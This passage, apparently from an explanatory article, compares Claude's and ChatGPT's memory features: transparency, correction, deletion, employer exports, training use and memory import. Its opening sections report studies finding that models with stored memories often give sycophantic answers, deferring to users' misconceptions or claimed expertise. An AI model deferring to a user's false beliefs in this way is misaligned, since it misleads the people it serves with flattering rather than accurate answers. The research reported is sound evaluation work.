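| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
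| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For Claude, the profile had a far larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile mattered more than the facts about the user. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that a profile doesn't always make a model more agreeable. The participants were all students, and the researchers built the profiles with their own prompts because they had no access to the companies' memory systems. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how sycophantic Claude becomes with Anthropic's memory.

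*Recalling Too Well* (2026) supports the contrast between profiles and transcripts. It tested five models with three memory systems on questions with known answers, using generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. The models gave wrong answers more often with a memory system than with the plain chat history, and the step that extracts memories from the chat contributed substantially to the errors. This may be because a short entry keeps the user's belief but drops the discussion around it. If so, chat search, which retrieves original passages, may be safer in this respect than either of Claude's stored memories, but neither study tested Claude's search.

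*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rates. The researchers gave 18 models an average of about ten memories, followed by a question that the model should answer without regard to the user's beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave at least one sycophantic answer in three attempts on 83.5% of the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 on 87.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 59%. The median across all models was 97.8%. On the first attempt alone, the three models' rates were 68.5%, 76% and 36%. Five of the models were also tested without any memories as a control, and their average was about 30%.

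The researchers generated the memories and questions artificially, using a search that favoured combinations likely to make models fail, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. But the comparison with the control is still useful evidence. When Pulipaka and colleagues replaced each user's memories with those of a random other user, failures fell by more than half, so the content of the memories was causing much of the sycophancy. Anthropic has since released newer models, and these results don't show whether those models behave better.

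A strict filter that allowed only memories closely matching the question into the context window reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%. However, in cases that called for helpful memories, the rate at which models failed to make full use of them rose from 20% to 97%. Instructing the models never to treat the user's beliefs as fact, along with guidance on which memories were relevant, gave a better balance between the two kinds of failure.

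Claude's sensitive-topics setting leaves out religion, politics and health by default, so it would exclude some of the memories in this test. But Anthropic designed Claude's memory to keep a user's professional context, and the largest group of questions, 81 of the 200, involved professional beliefs, such as a claim to expertise that the model then deferred to. The models failed those questions 93% of the time on average.

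## Seeing, correcting, deleting and moving memories

A user who can read what Claude has stored can remove a false claim to expertise before the model defers to it again. Anthropic has promoted this transparency. When memory reached individual subscribers in October 2025, Anthropic promised "complete transparency" in a press release and said users would see the "actual synthesis, not vague summaries", according to Mashable's *Anthropic expands Claude memory to all paid users* (2025). BGR reported that Anthropic saw transparency as what set Claude's memory apart.

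The wording is a little odd, because the displayed text was itself a summary. Anthropic presumably meant that users would read the same text that its software loads into the context window. That promise is useful but limited, because a user could read the whole synthesis without knowing which conversation a sentence came from or whether Claude had used it in a particular reply.

### What Claude shows

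Chat search does well on both points. Besides the visible search step, Claude's reply includes links to the past conversations it refers to and an option to delete those conversations. Anyone who doubts a statement can check the original. The links don't cover relevant chats that the search missed.

Users could read the whole memory summary in their settings. Khemani needed a special prompt to see ChatGPT's profile, but found Claude's in the settings. Claude also kept a list of the corrections a user had asked for, so that the user could withdraw any that no longer applied. Willison welcomed being able to see and edit the summary. Anthropic's claim was therefore true of the contents of memory.

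Memory topics are easier to correct, because users can open each one and edit it by hand or delete it. Anthropic gives the example of fixing a company's old name in one file so that Claude uses the right name in every later conversation. Users had been able to read the summary since 2025, which The Next Web overlooked when it called the list of topics their first chance to see exactly what the system keeps about them.

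Users can't easily trace an individual reply to the memory behind it. Anthropic describes links to past chats only for replies that use search. If Claude relies on a topic, the user has to open the list and work out which entry Claude used. Khemani's account of Claude covers the summary but not the topics, so Anthropic's own statement is the only evidence that the new list contains everything.

### What ChatGPT shows

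ChatGPT's memory was once more open than Claude's. In 2024, its saved memories were a list that users could read and delete items from. In April 2025, OpenAI added a profile, drawn from past chats, that users couldn't see.

Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, described discovering the feature by accident. He asked ChatGPT to put a dog in a pelican costume, and the picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay, where he lives. ChatGPT explained that he had mentioned the town before. He also had to repeat a test of whether a model could guess where a photo was taken, because ChatGPT already had access to his location from earlier chats. With saved memories, he could delete any note that got in the way, but he wrote that the new feature "removes that control completely".

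Willison used a prompt that another user had shared to get ChatGPT to print its profile of him. The profile covered his programming work, his cooking and his fondness for pelicans, along with technical data such as his device and the share of his recent messages with "bad interaction quality". He conceded that the details were well chosen, but objected that ChatGPT added all of them to his conversations without his permission.

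OpenAI has since responded with two features. It launched Sources on 5 May 2026, according to UD's *The Hidden Memory Problem in Every ChatGPT Conversation* (2026), a company blog post. In June it added ChatGPT's memory summary, a page where users can read and correct an overview of what ChatGPT knows about them.

Khemani points out that this page shows a summary of a summary. A model condenses the user's conversations into a profile, and a model then condenses that profile into the text on the page. OpenAI confirms the second step in its announcement, writing that users can review memories "through a summary of them". On its help page, OpenAI adds that the overview may leave out some of what ChatGPT remembers, such as minor details or anything from a source that the page doesn't list separately. ChatGPT can therefore use a wrong detail that the user can't see on the page.

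Some users wanted the old list back. On OpenAI's forum, Deltarune argued in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* that an automatic summary can't preserve exact details and exceptions. Another user in the thread feared that a detailed record of a business would be reduced to "the user works in jewelry". These complaints come from people who used saved memories heavily, and they don't show how common the problem is. A moderator replied that OpenAI did not intend the summary to replace saved memories. Users can switch back to the old list where OpenAI offers that option.

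Sources is the better of OpenAI's two additions. It can appear below an answer and list the past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails that contributed to the answer. Depending on the item, the user can open it, correct it, delete it or mark it as not relevant. OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor, but it still explains an answer much more fully than Claude's links, which lead only to past chats. Anthropic does offer a fuller list of what its product remembers.

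### A trip that never happened

ChatGPT had recorded Khemani's holiday in Thailand alongside a trip to Turkey that he never took. Connecting his email, which contained the flight and hotel bookings for Thailand, didn't fix the mistake. He could see the error only because he had made ChatGPT print its profile of him.

With the controls of October 2026, he might spot Turkey in ChatGPT's memory summary. If the summary left it out, he would have to wait for an answer that mentioned his time there. Sources might then point him to the chat where he had compared the two countries.

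To correct the record, he could type "I went to Thailand and have never been to Turkey" into the text field on the summary page. The option "Don't mention this again" would be a poor choice because it makes ChatGPT refer to the trip less often but doesn't delete the source. To remove the trip, he would have to delete the chat, even if he had archived it, and every mention of the trip in the summary, saved memories and files. Willison found in 2025 that archiving a chat kept it from influencing later ones, but OpenAI now lists archived chats among the places to clear.

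If he only corrected the memory, the old chat would stay in his history. Dreaming builds memory from past chats, and OpenAI doesn't explain how Dreaming weighs a user's correction against the chat that caused the error.

Khemani does not report the same mistake in Claude. If Claude had saved a topic saying he visited both countries, he would find it by reading through the list, since a reply that mentioned Turkey would not link to the topic. He could then edit the line himself or tell Claude in a chat that he never went, and the next conversation would have the right version.

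The original chat would remain, and on a paid plan Claude could still find it by searching. That would do little harm, because the chat correctly shows that Turkey was only an option. Claude might misread it and save the trip again, but Anthropic doesn't describe any routine process that rereads old chats to write topics.

Deleting the chat in Claude and not raising the topic again would be a mistake, because the false trip would stay in memory and he would lose the conversation that showed it was false.

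### What deletion leaves behind

Under the memory summary, when a user deleted a chat, Anthropic removed whatever the summary had drawn from it within 24 hours. Topics stay when the user deletes the conversation they came from, and Anthropic gives no reason for the change. The likely reason is that the summary was rewritten every day and could leave out a deleted chat, whereas a topic is a separate note that Claude has already written.

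| What the user does | Claude's memory summary | Claude's memory topics, November 2026 | ChatGPT, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The summary loses that chat's content within 24 hours | Topics from the chat stay | Saved memories from the chat stay |
| Deletes a single memory | The chat stays | The chat stays | The chat stays |
| Pauses memory or turns it off | The summary stays, unused | Topics stay, unused | Past chats stay and can feed memory later |
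| Deletes all memory | The summary and all project memories go | All topics and project memories go | What the summary page shows goes; past chats stay |

This matters most to someone who deletes a chat because they regret what they said in it. Anthropic says the chat disappears from the user's history immediately and from its storage systems within 30 days. But if Claude saved a topic about the user's quarrel with a colleague, it can keep using that topic in new conversations until the user deletes it too. OpenAI also keeps saved memories when a user deletes the chat they came from, and it warns users about this. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Asking users whether to delete the related memories when they delete a chat would solve most of this problem.

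Pausing memory suits someone who wants a few weeks of conversations without it and expects to use it again later. Claude keeps everything it had, including any sensitive topics the user had allowed, and uses all of it again when the pause ends. A reset is permanent, and Claude starts from nothing if the user turns memory back on.

Users who pause memory apparently also have to turn it back on before they can delete an individual memory. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that users could delete individual memories "at any time", but by November it had changed this to "while memory is on".

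In ChatGPT, the closest option to a reset is "Delete and turn off memory". It leaves past chats in place, so users have to delete those too for a lasting clean-up. Some accounts have a separate switch for chat history. Turning it off does more than pausing memory in Claude, because OpenAI then schedules the information ChatGPT remembered from past chats to be deleted within 30 days.

### What an employer can export or erase

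Anthropic says that owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can't view or edit a member's individual memories. But owners can obtain the standard export of conversation history, which includes memory entries, so the restriction seems to apply only to the settings page. If an employee has allowed Claude to remember sensitive topics, the employer can probably read those memories.

In August 2026, an owner who turned memory off for an organisation immediately and permanently deleted every member's entries. By November, Anthropic had changed this so that turning memory off only stops Claude from using and saving it. An owner can no longer delete everyone's entries by carelessly changing the setting, but while memory is off for the organisation, members can't see or delete their own entries, which still appear in exports.

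If an organisation has set its own retention period for chats and uses the merged version of chat and Cowork, Anthropic deletes any memory entry that Claude hasn't updated within that period, except in project memory. Such a rule would eventually delete an old deadline that nobody had mentioned again. Anthropic describes no such expiry for individual subscribers.

Enterprise accounts also have an audit log. It records when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation, but not when a member edits an entry.

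### Whether the companies train on it

Anthropic trains its models on the regular chats of free users and individual subscribers if they allow it. When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2025, the setting was on by default, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reported that work, government and education accounts were exempt.

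It is less clear whether this covers memories. On its privacy page, Anthropic lists the entire conversation, custom styles and preferences as material it may use, but doesn't mention memory entries. That omission doesn't exempt them. Anything in a topic probably appeared in a chat first, so a user who allows training has usually already given Anthropic the same information.

OpenAI says more explicitly that, on personal accounts, it may use both chats and "remembered information" to improve its models when the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. By default, it doesn't train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces.

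Users can turn training off at both companies. At Anthropic, this keeps both new and stored chats out of future training runs, but it can't undo training that has already begun, as Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains. The exception for conversations flagged for safety review still applies, and feedback is another exception. If a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after separating it from the user's identity.

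### Moving memories to another assistant

Anthropic has let users import and export memories since September 2025. To import memories, the user copies a prompt into their old assistant. *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives the prompt in full. The prompt instructs the assistant to list every stored memory and everything it has learned from past conversations, in the user's own words where possible and with dates if available. The assistant is also told not to summarise or omit anything, and to confirm at the end whether the list is complete.

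The user then pastes the answer into a box in Claude's settings and clicks "Add to memory". Claude picks out the key information and saves it as separate entries, which the user can review.

The method works with almost any chatbot because it needs no cooperation from the other company. Its weakness is that a model writes the list and can leave things out or get them wrong. Asking the same model whether the list is complete is a weak check. Errors transfer too, so Khemani's Turkish trip could become a new entry in Claude's memory. The user can at least remove it, or anything private, before pasting the list.

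Anthropic calls the import experimental and warns that it may not always work. It also says Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, which fits poorly with its newer statement that Claude remembers the people and places in a user's life.

Users can export their memories by copying them from the settings page or asking Claude to write them out verbatim. Anthropic also includes them in its data exports. Copying from the settings page is safer than asking Claude, which may not repeat the text correctly.

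Anthropic says it offers these controls so that users are free to leave. In October 2025 it said users could export their memories at any time, with "No lock-in", according to The Verge's *Anthropic’s Claude chatbot is getting a ‘memory’ upgrade* (2025). The commercial motive became easier to see on 2 March 2026, when Anthropic made memory free. Earlier that day, according to Engadget, it had made importing memories from competitors easier. Bloomberg presented the free release as a bid to win users from ChatGPT.

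The two motives are compatible, and a user who switches benefits either way. But the product does more for people arriving than for people leaving. Newcomers get a prepared prompt, a box to paste into and a button that opens a chat about what Claude has learned. Someone who leaves gets text to copy and has to find out what the next assistant will do with it. The copied text leaves out the old conversations that chat search depends on. It also doesn't update, so people like Khemani, who use several assistants at once, still have to update each one separately when something in their lives changes.
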